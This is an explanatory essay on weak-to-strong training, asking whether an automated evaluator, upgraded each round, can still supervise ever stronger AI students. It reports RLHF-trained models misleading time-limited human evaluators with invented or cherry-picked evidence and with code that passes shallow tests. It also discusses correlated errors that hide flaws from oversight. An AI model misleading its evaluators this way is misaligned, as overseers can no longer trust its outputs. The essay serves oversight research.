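# Can a repeatedly improved weak supervisor keep pace with superintelligent students in weak-to-strong training?

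## What is weak-to-strong training, and why would its supervisor have to improve?

In weak-to-strong training, a less capable person or model (the supervisor) labels or grades the examples from which a more capable AI model (the student) learns. Researchers study it because they expect to need it. Companies shape today's models partly through human judgments of model outputs, and people may soon have to judge models that are superhuman (better than people at a task or range of tasks) or superintelligent (far better than people at nearly all tasks). Models are improving faster than people's ability to judge their work. One proposed remedy is to use a model, called an automated evaluator, as the supervisor and upgrade it each time a stronger student appears. Nobody has run this loop with students whose work humans cannot check, so it is an open question whether the evaluator would stay accurate.

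### Training by rating

The standard way to train a model on human verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers take a language model that has learned to predict text (pretraining) and train it on a smaller set of examples until it follows instructions (fine-tuning). Next, they show people several answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the fine-tuned model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. People rate only a sample of answers, and the reward model extends their verdicts, including their mistakes, to the rest.

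All this works because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. So people can train a model to produce better work than their own, as long as they can still recognise better work. In *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give two reasons why people would lose this ability. The task may become too complex for even experts to label reliably, or the model may become so much better than the experts that they miss its flaws. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked, whether the assistant describes it honestly, or whether it is safe to run.

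A milder version of the breakdown is already measurable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with ordinary RLHF, some to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, and paid people to judge outputs from before and after. Readers had three minutes per question, and programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. Their error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On one version of the question task it rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance, and they accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers, up from 41.0%.

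Training had changed the outputs that the evaluators judged, while their own ability stayed the same. Wrong answers now came with invented or cherry-picked evidence, and faulty programs passed the simple tests that a person writes in ten minutes. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied on similar surface signs, such as an answer's length, formality and number of citations. The time limits in the RLHF experiment matter because people without them can settle most of those questions. The experiment is good evidence that training against a judge reduces the judge's accuracy, but only indirect evidence about students whose work a person could not check even with unlimited time.

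### The 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues had no superhuman model to test people against, so they used an analogy. A small model plays the human and a large one plays the superhuman model. The procedure for any one task is short:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth, meaning the correct labels. This is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label fresh examples. These are the weak labels, and some of them are wrong.
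3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels alone.
4. Fine-tune the same large model separately on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling, the best that the student could be expected to reach.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling model would score 1.

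The answer might never be above 0, because step 3 trains the student to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the errors. The student might still outperform the supervisor through elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge it already has rather than teaching it something new. A model that can write complicated code probably also learned a lot during pretraining about whether code does what someone asked for. If so, the weak labels only have to indicate which question to answer, and the student can answer it better than the supervisor did.

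Burns and colleagues ran this on pretrained models from the GPT-4 series, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. With plain fine-tuning in step 3, students almost always beat their supervisors, though the margin depended heavily on the task.

On language tasks (22 datasets turned into two-way choices, on matters from ethics to sentiment), GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at about the level of GPT-2, a much earlier OpenAI model. "Half" is a rough summary, since Burns and colleagues also give a median PGR of only about 25% for their smallest supervisor paired with their largest student. On chess puzzles, where the student had to find the best move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, where the student had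 to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%.

Of the three tasks, reward modelling gave the poorest result. This is the most worrying result here because reward modelling is also the task most like training a new evaluator from an old one. An automated evaluator does much the same job as a reward model, which is to judge how good an output is.

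PGR is also hard to compare across papers because it counts skill the student had before it saw any weak labels. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a student averaged 73.8% on five sets of general-knowledge questions without fine-tuning, while its supervisor averaged 43.1%. Plain training on weak labels raised the student's score to 74.7%, and training on ground truth instead raised it to 81.2%, which gives a PGR of 83%. *Trust Functions* measures improvement from the student's score before fine-tuning, which makes the same result 12%. The paper's own method, which discards weak labels that a small, separately trained network scores as unreliable, raised the student's score to 80.9%, or 96% on the paper's scale.

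Methods have improved a good deal since 2023, although *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) still describes partial recovery as the typical outcome. The most striking gain is on chat preferences, a task closely related to reward modelling. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reached a PGR of 0.23 on this task by tuning earlier methods by hand, and 0.97 with a method that a team of AI agents found. The agents could submit each attempt and receive its PGR, which requires ground truth to compute. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' approach produced no statistically significant improvement when tried on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model.

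### Why a fixed supervisor falls behind

Rearranging the PGR formula gives the student's shortfall, the distance between what it does and what it could have done:

ceiling − student = (1 − PGR) × (ceiling − supervisor)

In the example above the shortfall is 0.4 × 20, or 8 points. Now suppose a stronger model comes along with a ceiling of 95%, while the supervisor stays at 60% and PGR stays at 0.6. The new student reaches 81%, so it is better than the last one, but its shortfall has grown to 14 points. If the old student, at 72%, had taken over as supervisor, the new one would have reached 85.8%, with a shortfall of about 9. (This assumes that PGR is the same whichever supervisor does the labelling, which is a lot to assume.)

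The best argument for leaving the supervisor fixed is that PGR rose with student size on the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, and might rise fast enough to make up for the supervisor's lack of improvement. On chess, however, larger students trained by the same supervisor recovered a smaller share of the gap. A fixed supervisor might therefore be good enough for some tasks and hopeless for others, and nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance which kind of task overseeing superhuman models will be.

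Student models are improving quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks a "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the estimate for software tasks rose from about five hours to about twelve between two Claude models released two and a half months apart, though the uncertainty range for the second figure is 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the rapid improvement has continued in public models and is getting harder to measure.

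Human judgement has no comparable curve. People can judge somewhat more accurately with more time, better tools or more expert reviewers, and the evaluators who had three minutes per question would surely have done better with thirty. But the cost rises with the amount of work to check. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a comparison by a leading model costs less than a cent. He also notes that the human cost stays roughly constant while models keep getting better at the job. Models have already taken over much of the rating for that reason alone, well before anyone needed them to see what people could not.

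*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) makes the case for an evaluator that developers can replace repeatedly, in contrast to people, who have a "fixed supervisory capacity". In each round of this scheme, called recursive weak-to-strong generalization, a supervisor trains a student, and the strongest student that counts as aligned (doing what people intend) becomes the next evaluator. The supervisor is then never more than one generation behind its student.

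The same METR results raise a problem for this plan, because the rapid gains are on tasks with answers that a computer can check, which need a clever evaluator least. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A student can therefore be a generation ahead at producing work but hardly ahead at judging it, in which case promoting it to evaluator gains less than its headline ability suggests.

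### What it would mean to keep pace

To keep pace, the supervisor must stay accurate on the outputs of the student it is currently training. It can be somewhat less capable than the student, as it is in weak-to-strong training, because judging outputs is easier than producing them. But its accuracy can fall even while it improves, if the student improves faster or learns to produce errors that the supervisor misses.

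An evaluator should be tested separately on the hardest outputs, because its overall accuracy can be high even if it fails on them. For example, an evaluator that judges 900 routine outputs with 98% accuracy and guesses on the other 100, getting half of them right, has an overall accuracy of 93%. Yet it contributes nothing on the cases that only the newest student can handle, which are the cases developers wanted a better evaluator for.

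The question can be tested by measuring whether the supervisor's accuracy on the student's hardest outputs holds steady, falls slowly or collapses over successive rounds. If accuracy holds steady, the loop can continue for as long as there are new students to train. A slow fall might be acceptable, depending on the number of rounds. An evaluator that starts at 90% and loses two points a round is still at 84% after three rounds, which may be enough to be useful, but it is at 70% after ten. Collapse means accuracy near or below chance, as with the readers who were wrong 58.5% of the time. Measuring accuracy requires ground truth, which experimenters have for today's tasks but would not have for work that no one can check. A small set of trusted labels from outside the loop (anchor labels) could stand in for it, if someone can still produce them.

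"Accuracy" can also mean accuracy about facts and task success or accuracy about what people want. Questions of the first kind, such as whether a proof is valid or a program runs correctly, have right answers even when nobody can find them, and a more capable evaluator should generally find more of them. To illustrate the second kind, Lambert contrasts the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with a choice between two poems about an optimistic goldfish. Which poem is better depends on who is reading, and more knowledge of the world does not settle it. An evaluator could become expert at finding bugs in a program that deletes old records without getting better at telling whether the user wanted them deleted.

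Experiments often don't separate the two, because both kinds of label go into the same formula. In the chess task, ground truth is the best move. In the reward-modelling task, it is the answer the human raters chose, which, as Lambert points out, is often just the better of the ones on offer and may not be correct. A PGR of 1 on chess would mean that the student plays as well as if it had learned from the true solutions. On reward modelling, it would mean that the student predicts the raters' choices as well as if it had been trained on them directly, including the choices they made because an answer was long or confidently worded.

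## How would the supervisor be improved from one round to the next?

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* proposes a human phase followed by an automated phase. In the human phase, students are better than people at many tasks, but not by a huge margin, so people can still supervise them with help. Developers combine the verdicts of several evaluators, and AI assistants supply information or arguments, which researchers call scalable oversight. In the automated phase, students are so far ahead that human verdicts add almost nothing, even with help, so developers switch to recursive weak-to-strong generalization.

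### The loop and its assumptions

The paper sketches the automated phase in a few paragraphs and a diagram. Here is the loop spelled out, with what each step takes for granted:

1. Make the strongest aligned student from the human phase the evaluator. Later rounds can inherit its faults, so it has to be trustworthy.
2. Choose a new student one generation more capable. The step has to be small enough for the evaluator's labels to be useful.
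3. Find tasks close to the limit of what the new student can do. The tasks have to get harder as fast as the students get better.
4. Train the student on the evaluator's labels or grades. The student has to learn what the labels are getting at without copying the mistakes in them.
5. Check that the student is aligned. There has to be a test that an unaligned student would fail.
6. Make the student the new evaluator and choose a stronger student for it to train. Getting better at the tasks has to have made it a better judge of them.

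The alignment check is the least developed part. The paper refers to the "aligned" student throughout but gives no test of alignment. Its conclusion leaves verification to future work, along with ways to prevent "value drift" (a gradual change in the evaluator's standards) and the first feasibility experiments on the loop. Using the current evaluator for the check would be circular, because it would tend to pass any fault it had taught the student.

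*Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar loop with a partial remedy. After each round, developers would try to provoke harmful behaviour from the new student, then correct what they found using examples from people and earlier models. This adds evidence from outside the evaluator's labels. But it only catches failures that someone can provoke and recognise, which gets harder as students become more capable than people.

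"One generation" is also a vague measure of a small step. Between the two Claude models that Cotra compared, the estimated time horizon more than doubled. Kim and colleagues argue that if a step is too large, the student copies the supervisor's errors, but if it is too small, the student may not yet know enough about the harder task for the labels to elicit anything. They would therefore adjust the step size after each round, starting small and increasing it as the labels become more reliable. This seems risky, because the largest steps would come last, when people are least able to check the results. It also depends on the labels becoming more reliable, which is what the loop is supposed to achieve.

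Kim and colleagues illustrate harder tasks with a sequence from mathematics, running from arithmetic through calculus to the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when they wrote. Mathematics is a favourable case because people broadly agree on which problems are harder and a computer can check a formal proof. The equivalent sequence for advising a government is much less clear. If people cannot do the tasks themselves, they might have to rank them by how often models fail, and they would need an accurate evaluator to count the failures.

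Developers may also have to train the student as a judge before promoting it to evaluator. The most capable grader they have for that training may be the evaluator the student is about to replace.

### What the experiments tested

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* tests only the human phase, with small models standing in for people. No student went on to supervise another model. All the experiments use SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and the model's task is to decide whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. Half of the proposed answers are correct, so guessing scores 50%.

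In some of the experiments, the researchers combined supervisors. They fine-tuned 17 copies of GPT-2-small, the smallest GPT-2 model, each on a different random resample of the training data, and pooled the copies' predictions into weak labels for larger GPT-2 students. They then did the same with seven copies of GPT-2-medium, the next size up.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | GPT-2-medium student | GPT-2-large student | GPT-2-XL student |
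|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2-small | 66.1% | 65.9% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| 17 GPT-2-small combined | 68.9% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| One GPT-2-medium | 69.4% | – | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| Seven GPT-2-medium combined | 71.4% | – | 72.7% | 73.8% |

Combining the small supervisors raised their accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The medium student gained 1.9 points, the large student 1.2, and the XL student nothing. The paper suggests that the gap between GPT-2-small and GPT-2-XL may be too wide for a somewhat better supervisor to help, and on that basis argues for a gap of one generation.

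That may be right, but the evidence is weak. With 2,000 test items, each score has a standard error of about one percentage point. In the paper's next experiment, a single GPT-2-small supervisor scored 68.5%, almost as much as the 17 combined scored in this one.

A comparison that the paper does not discuss is better evidence for the loop. The pooled verdicts of the 17 small supervisors were almost as accurate as those of one GPT-2-medium, at 68.9% against 69.4%. Yet the XL student reached only 68.2% when trained on the small supervisors' labels, compared with 73.0% on the medium one's. That 4.8-point difference is hard to attribute to chance in the test items. Pooling removes mistakes that only a few of the small supervisors make, but not those that most of them share, and the student may have learned the shared ones. Whatever the reason, the more capable supervisor produced a better student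 than its accuracy alone would lead us to expect, which is encouraging for a plan that keeps replacing the supervisor with a more capable model.

In the same table, however, all three students of the combined small supervisors scored slightly below the supervisors that had trained them, so promoting any of these students would have gained nothing.

The researchers also tried boosting, in which they trained supervisors one after another and made each concentrate on examples the earlier ones got wrong. This raised the combined supervisor's accuracy from 68.5% to 69.5% at best, and the XL student did slightly worse than before. In one version, the third supervisor scored 52%, barely better than guessing. An evaluator in the loop would have to be accurate on the hard cases its predecessor got wrong, and concentrating training on such cases did not produce a good supervisor here.

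Help from a stronger model worked better. In these experiments the supervisor was Qwen-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model, and the student was the larger Qwen-7B. Before the supervisor judged an answer, a copy of Qwen-7B without fine-tuning wrote background notes on the question. With the notes, the supervisor's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.9%, and the student's rose from 82.6% to 84.8%. Repeating the procedure 11 times and combining the verdicts brought the supervisor to 76.8% and the student to 85.1%, for total gains of 9.2 and 2.5 points.

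The student probably gained so little partly because it already knew most of the answers. Without fine-tuning, and with only five examples labelled by the unaided supervisor in its prompt, it scored 81.9%, nearly as much as after fine-tuning on 5,000 such labels. When the supervisor with notes labelled the five examples, the student scored 82.1%. Adding a confidence score to each label raised the score by about two points. The student may also have been close to its strong ceiling, but the paper reports no ceilings, so nobody can calculate PGR from its results.

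The notes came from the student's own base model, so the supervisor improved by using information the student already had. The notes are useful when they are correct, but they may also pass the student's mistakes to the supervisor, whose weak labels then reinforce them. These shared mistakes, called correlated errors, are dangerous because the two models' agreement hides them. The researchers could tell that the notes did more good than harm overall only because they had ground truth.

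Debate did not improve the supervisor in this setting. Two copies of Qwen-7B argued for and against each answer, and the supervisor read their arguments before judging. Its accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.2% after one round of debate and recovered to only 66.7% after three. In one example, the supervisor, when asked directly, rejected the answer that organic chemistry is the study of the chemistry of hydrogen, but it accepted that answer after one debater pointed out that hydrogen is abundant in living organisms.

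The paper suggests that the debaters followed instructions poorly and that the long prompts confused the supervisor. Later studies of debate used better models, so this result is weak evidence about debate in general. But it shows that help from a stronger model can make a weak supervisor worse.

### Earlier versions of the idea

In 2014, long before weak-to-strong training, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the idea of working up in small steps, which he called bootstrapping. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then oversee one that is smarter still. In his version, the overseer is a person who consults the current model, so the overseer improves as the model does.

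*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this into a training method called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to several copies of the current model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. After that, the person and copies of the improved model can answer slightly harder questions, and the process repeats. For example, to find the length of the shortest route between two points in a network, the person could ask how far each neighbour of the starting point is from the destination, take the smallest answer and add one.

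The supervisor here is the whole team, which Christiano and colleagues describe as "modestly smarter" than the model working alone. So the student learns from a supervisor stronger than itself, the reverse of weak-to-strong training.

The method was tested on five toy problems, including route-finding in a network of 64 points. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person, so the result shows that the training process can be stable, but not that people can split up the questions they actually want to ask.

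In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which the previous model helps a person to judge the next one. If the new model writes a novel, its predecessor might summarise the plot, check the grammar and track how the characters develop. The person still makes the final judgement, but helpers do more of the work with each round. Their help has to cover everything that matters, because nothing would constrain the new model on an aspect that nobody assessed. Leike and colleagues left open whether a helper's mistakes would grow from round to round or whether training could dampen them.

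Their scheme trains each helper specifically to assist with evaluation, so it does not rely on a model that is good at a task also being good at judging it. It still requires judging to be easier than doing the task. Leike and colleagues point out that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, unless the model also has to explain its answer. The converted version of SciQ is a yes-or-no task, so the supervisors in those experiments had to do the same job as their students, without the advantage that a judge usually has. A loop might do better on tasks such as writing programs.

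OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed a broader plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it with vast computing power, and use it to "iteratively align superintelligence". This model would do research as well as grade outputs, so it could in principle find a better training method rather than repeat the same one each round. The plan also included checks that the recursive loop lacks. OpenAI would automate the search for problematic behaviour and for problems inside the model, and would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

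Bootstrapping, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling all keep a person involved and make the supervisor stronger than it would be alone, by giving it more time, more copies or more help. Christiano and colleagues consider the person essential because there is no outside measure of a good answer, only the person's way of combining the smaller answers, which usually involves value judgments. The automated phase of recursive weak-to-strong generalization neither strengthens the supervisor in these ways nor involves a person. The person's absence matters most for questions about what people want, because the evaluator would have to rely on what its predecessors learned under human supervision, unless someone kept adding anchor labels.

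Burns and colleagues had already tried a short chain of models. On chess puzzles, they trained two students of intermediate size in turn, each on its predecessor's labels, and used the second to label puzzles for the final, largest student. This recovered more of the performance gap than training the final student directly on the original supervisor's labels, especially for larger students. In preliminary tests, the same approach helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. This did not surprise them, because chess was the only one of the three tasks on which PGR had fallen as the gap between supervisor and student widened. Intermediate models may therefore help only on tasks where a wider gap lowers PGR.

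### Replacing the evaluator or training it further

In the recursive loop, a more capable model takes over as evaluator. Developers could instead keep the same evaluator and train it further, for instance on its own judgments. Kim and colleagues treat these as separate approaches because they distinguish a model's capacity (its knowledge and skills) from its capability (how well it performs). They argue that training a model on its own outputs can bring out existing capacity but cannot add any. A larger model with more pretraining does have more capacity, so replacing the evaluator could continue to work after self-training stops helping. Their argument does not apply to an evaluator that learns from outside information, such as the results of running a program, because it can learn something new without being replaced.

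Replacing an evaluator also has drawbacks. Developers may have spent months learning where the old one goes wrong, and much of that knowledge will not apply to its successor. The successor also learned from the old evaluator's labels, so it may have some of the same faults as well as new ones.

Huang and colleagues propose a design in which the student never becomes the evaluator. An attacker model writes prompts meant to expose the student's weaknesses. A separate critic judges the student's answers and explains their faults, while people label a small share of the cases. The critic can specialise in judging, and developers can track its record over time. But improving the student does not automatically improve the critic, so the critic could fall behind the student, just as a human supervisor could.

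Developers could combine the two approaches by rebuilding the critic from each new pretrained model and testing every version on the same anchor labels. They would then know whether the new critic was better than the old one, at least on work that people can still check.

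## When does one round produce a student better than its supervisor?

The loop can make progress only if a student trained on flawed labels becomes better than the model that produced them. This can happen when the student already represents the task well and the supervisor's mistakes are harder for it to learn than the correct answers.

Suppose a supervisor marks answers to science questions as correct or incorrect and gets 30% of them wrong. If its mistakes are random, no rule predicts them, so the student can best match the labels by learning which answers are actually correct. But if the supervisor accepts every long answer, a student can easily learn to do the same, and it will match the labels better than one that learns which answers are correct.

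Burns and colleagues compared the two kinds of mistake at the same accuracy, using simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal representations of SciQ questions. When the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly, it hardly improved on them. When the researchers instead used true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a more extreme test on language tasks, they made copying trivial by including the supervisor's label in every prompt, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

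### When disagreement means improvement

A theorem by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relates the student's improvement to how much it still disagrees with its supervisor after training. The task is to predict a number, and error means the average squared distance from the truth. The "misfit" is the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the weak labels. Under the theorem's assumptions,

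student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

For example, suppose a student always gives the same score to two wordings of one answer, and the true score is 2. The supervisor scores the wordings 5 and 1, so its error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The student fits these labels best by predicting 3 for both. Its misfit is then (4 + 4)/2 = 4 and its error is 1, which matches the formula. The student drops the part of the supervisor's mistake that differed between the wordings but keeps the part that was the same for both.

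The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The student can represent the truth exactly.
- The predictors it can choose from form a convex set, meaning that a blend of any two is also in the set.
- Training finds the predictor in that set that is closest to the weak labels.

Convexity holds if developers train only the last layer of a network, but generally fails if they train the whole network, as Burns and colleagues did in their main experiments. A second theorem allows for a student that can only approximate the truth and sees a limited number of labels. It adds error terms that shrink as the student's representation improves and the number of labels grows. In experiments on synthetic data and on predicting molecular properties such as solubility, the gain was close to the misfit.

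The assumption that the student can represent the truth matters a great deal. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the worse one learned from the better one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The same thing happened when they kept the larger model as the student but pretrained both on very little data, because the smaller model then had the better representation. So a new evaluator's disagreement with its predecessor is a sign of progress only if there is some other reason to think the new one understands the task better.

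*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification tasks, such as judging whether an answer is correct. However, its guarantee requires an unusual training objective. In standard training, the penalty grows without limit as the student approaches certainty in an answer to which the supervisor gives a probability of only 60%. The paper's objective reverses the comparison between the two models' probabilities, which keeps this penalty moderate. The guarantee also still requires convexity, which the paper approximates by blending many classifiers (100, for instance) on top of the student's fixed representation. The theorem therefore does not closely match how developers usually fine-tune language models.

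### Correcting mistakes through similar examples

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain, without assuming convexity, how a student can correct its supervisor's errors. In their example, a very crude supervisor labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

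A student that only counts words could learn the supervisor's rule perfectly without improving on the supervisor. Lang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on representations from SentenceBERT, a model that gives similar representations to texts with similar meanings. Suppose the supervisor labels a glowing review negative because it mentions a "horrible" villain, but correctly labels paraphrases of the review that contain "incredible". A student that treats paraphrases alike cannot copy the mistake without also getting those paraphrases wrong.

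For a student that gives every example the same label as all its paraphrases, and that does not stray too far from the weak labels, the result is roughly

student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + supervisor's error × (1 − 1.5c)

Here c measures how well paraphrases connect the correctly labelled examples to the wrongly labelled ones. For example, if c is 0.5, any large group containing 40% of the correctly labelled reviews has paraphrases among at least 20% of the wrongly labelled ones. The supervisor must also be right more often than wrong within each class. A more general version of the theorem requires only that the student give most examples the same label as most of their paraphrases.

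Disagreement with the supervisor counts against the student in Lang and colleagues' formula but in its favour in the theorem of Charikar and colleagues. Charikar and colleagues assume that the student picks the closest match to the supervisor's labels from a set that includes the truth, so any remaining disagreement reflects the supervisor's mistakes. Lang and colleagues do not assume this, so the disagreement could come from the student's own mistakes.

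Lang and colleagues measured c separately for each class and calculated the bound with a slightly tighter version of the formula. The student's error is the highest across five training runs.

| Reviews that contain the rule's words | c | Supervisor's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

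The same round of training corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. An average over both classes would have hidden this difference. The student also learned to judge reviews that the supervisor had not labelled, with error rates of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones. It might therefore help for an evaluator in the loop to leave a case unlabelled when its confidence is low.

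The theory is harder to apply to the tasks the loop is meant for. Lang and colleagues needed true labels to measure c. They could also generate paraphrases of film reviews automatically, but it is much less clear what would count as a paraphrase of a million-line program.

### How large the gain can be

A student can also improve on its supervisor just by being bigger. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, studied two-layer networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed, so neither model has any pretraining. The student differs only in having more units. It learns the broad patterns in the weak labels first and the finer ones, which contain much of the supervisor's error, later. The student is better than its supervisor if training stops in between, but reproduces the supervisor if training continues indefinitely.

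The gain has a limit in these networks, which is roughly

student's error ≥ (supervisor's error)²

on a scale where a model that always answers zero has an error of 1. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could at best produce a student with an error of about 0.01, which is an enormous improvement. But a supervisor with an error of 0.9 could get its student down only to about 0.81, so a supervisor that knows almost nothing is almost useless.

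Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that stopping training at the right time reaches this limit if the target has a single level of complexity. (Their formulas approximate the networks' errors and closely match their simulations.) If the target mixes simple and complex parts, the best stopping time for one part can be wrong for another, and the student gains less. The student does not learn the target if the supervisor is too small to learn it at all.

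Other models of the problem lead to different results. Wu and Sahai found that, in a classification task with nearly random weak labels, the student either succeeds or guesses at random, depending on the conditions. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* shows that a weak supervisor's labels can even change the rate at which a student's error falls with scale. So I would not treat the squared-error limit as a general law, but it is a useful warning about very weak supervisors.

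### What pretraining contributes

Language models differ from random-feature networks, and pretraining seems to decide whether a language-model student can outperform its supervisor. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly available language models. Students from early snapshots failed to outperform their supervisors, but the ability emerged fairly sharply as pretraining continued. It also correlated with how far the model represented concepts as directions in its internal activity, which would make them easy for a simple classifier to read.

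Their theory treats learning the task as finding one direction in a space with a very large number of dimensions. A student that starts in a random direction makes almost no progress on a hard task, even with true labels. Pretraining starts it close enough to the right direction for training to pull it closer. That pull outweighs the supervisor's bias only while

distance from the truth > φ / μ

where φ is an upper limit on the bias and μ is the strength of the pull. The student therefore improves quickly at first and then levels off, and a less biased supervisor lets it get closer before it does. The proof guarantees this only for students that start within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the right direction, depending on the type of network, although in simulations a start up to about 50 degrees away could work.

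*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) describes the process as drawing out features that the student has already partly learned. In the paper's model, pretraining has taught the student which small subspace (a limited set of directions) is relevant to the task, but not the exact direction within it. Weak labels are enough for the student to find that direction. The number of examples it needs grows as the subspace's number of dimensions to the power of 1.5, regardless of the size of the whole space. For a subspace of 100 dimensions, this is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants. But the weak model's errors limit how precise the student can become, and the proof requires those errors to be small to begin with.

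Awano and Suzuki also prove that the student keeps its other abilities, whereas standard fine-tuning on correct labels can erase those that resemble the target task. In their comparison, the student learning from weak labels trains almost entirely on examples from the relevant subspace, while standard fine-tuning uses examples from the whole space. The choice of examples could account for much of the difference, so the result does not mean that weak labels are safer than correct ones.

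Some results from 2023 fit the idea that training draws out features the student already has. Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the student's internal representations, using true labels, and it averaged 72% on a set of language tasks. After they fine-tuned the student on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on true labels. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to extract from the student's representations. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, a large gain for this task.

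### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher

If a student filters out only some kinds of mistake, a more accurate supervisor can produce a worse student, so accuracy is an imperfect guide to a supervisor's value as a teacher. In the example of the two wordings, the supervisor had an error of 5 and produced a student with an error of 1. A second supervisor that scores both wordings 3.5 has an error of only 2.25, but its student copies those scores exactly and so also has an error of 2.25.

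*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes this argument in general form. The student's performance depends on how much of the supervisor's error remains after the student learns from it. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the supervisors' largest mistakes follow patterns that the student can represent.

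Burns and colleagues had found something similar in experiments. They made several sets of labels with identical accuracy but different errors. For instance, they flipped random labels in one set and the labels of the longest prompts in another. PGR varied widely between the sets. The argument might also explain why 17 pooled GPT-2-small supervisors trained a much worse student than one GPT-2-medium did, even though they were almost as accurate.

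Li and Cai also prove that developers cannot always tell from unlabelled data which supervisor is the better teacher. They construct two situations that look identical to developers who have no true labels, including in the answers the supervisors give. Training on the first supervisor's labels produces a student with a lower error than that supervisor in one situation and a higher error in the other. Developers need trusted labels to tell the two situations apart. The number they need depends on the number and size of the unresolved differences between the candidate students, not on the size of the student's representation, so it may be manageable.

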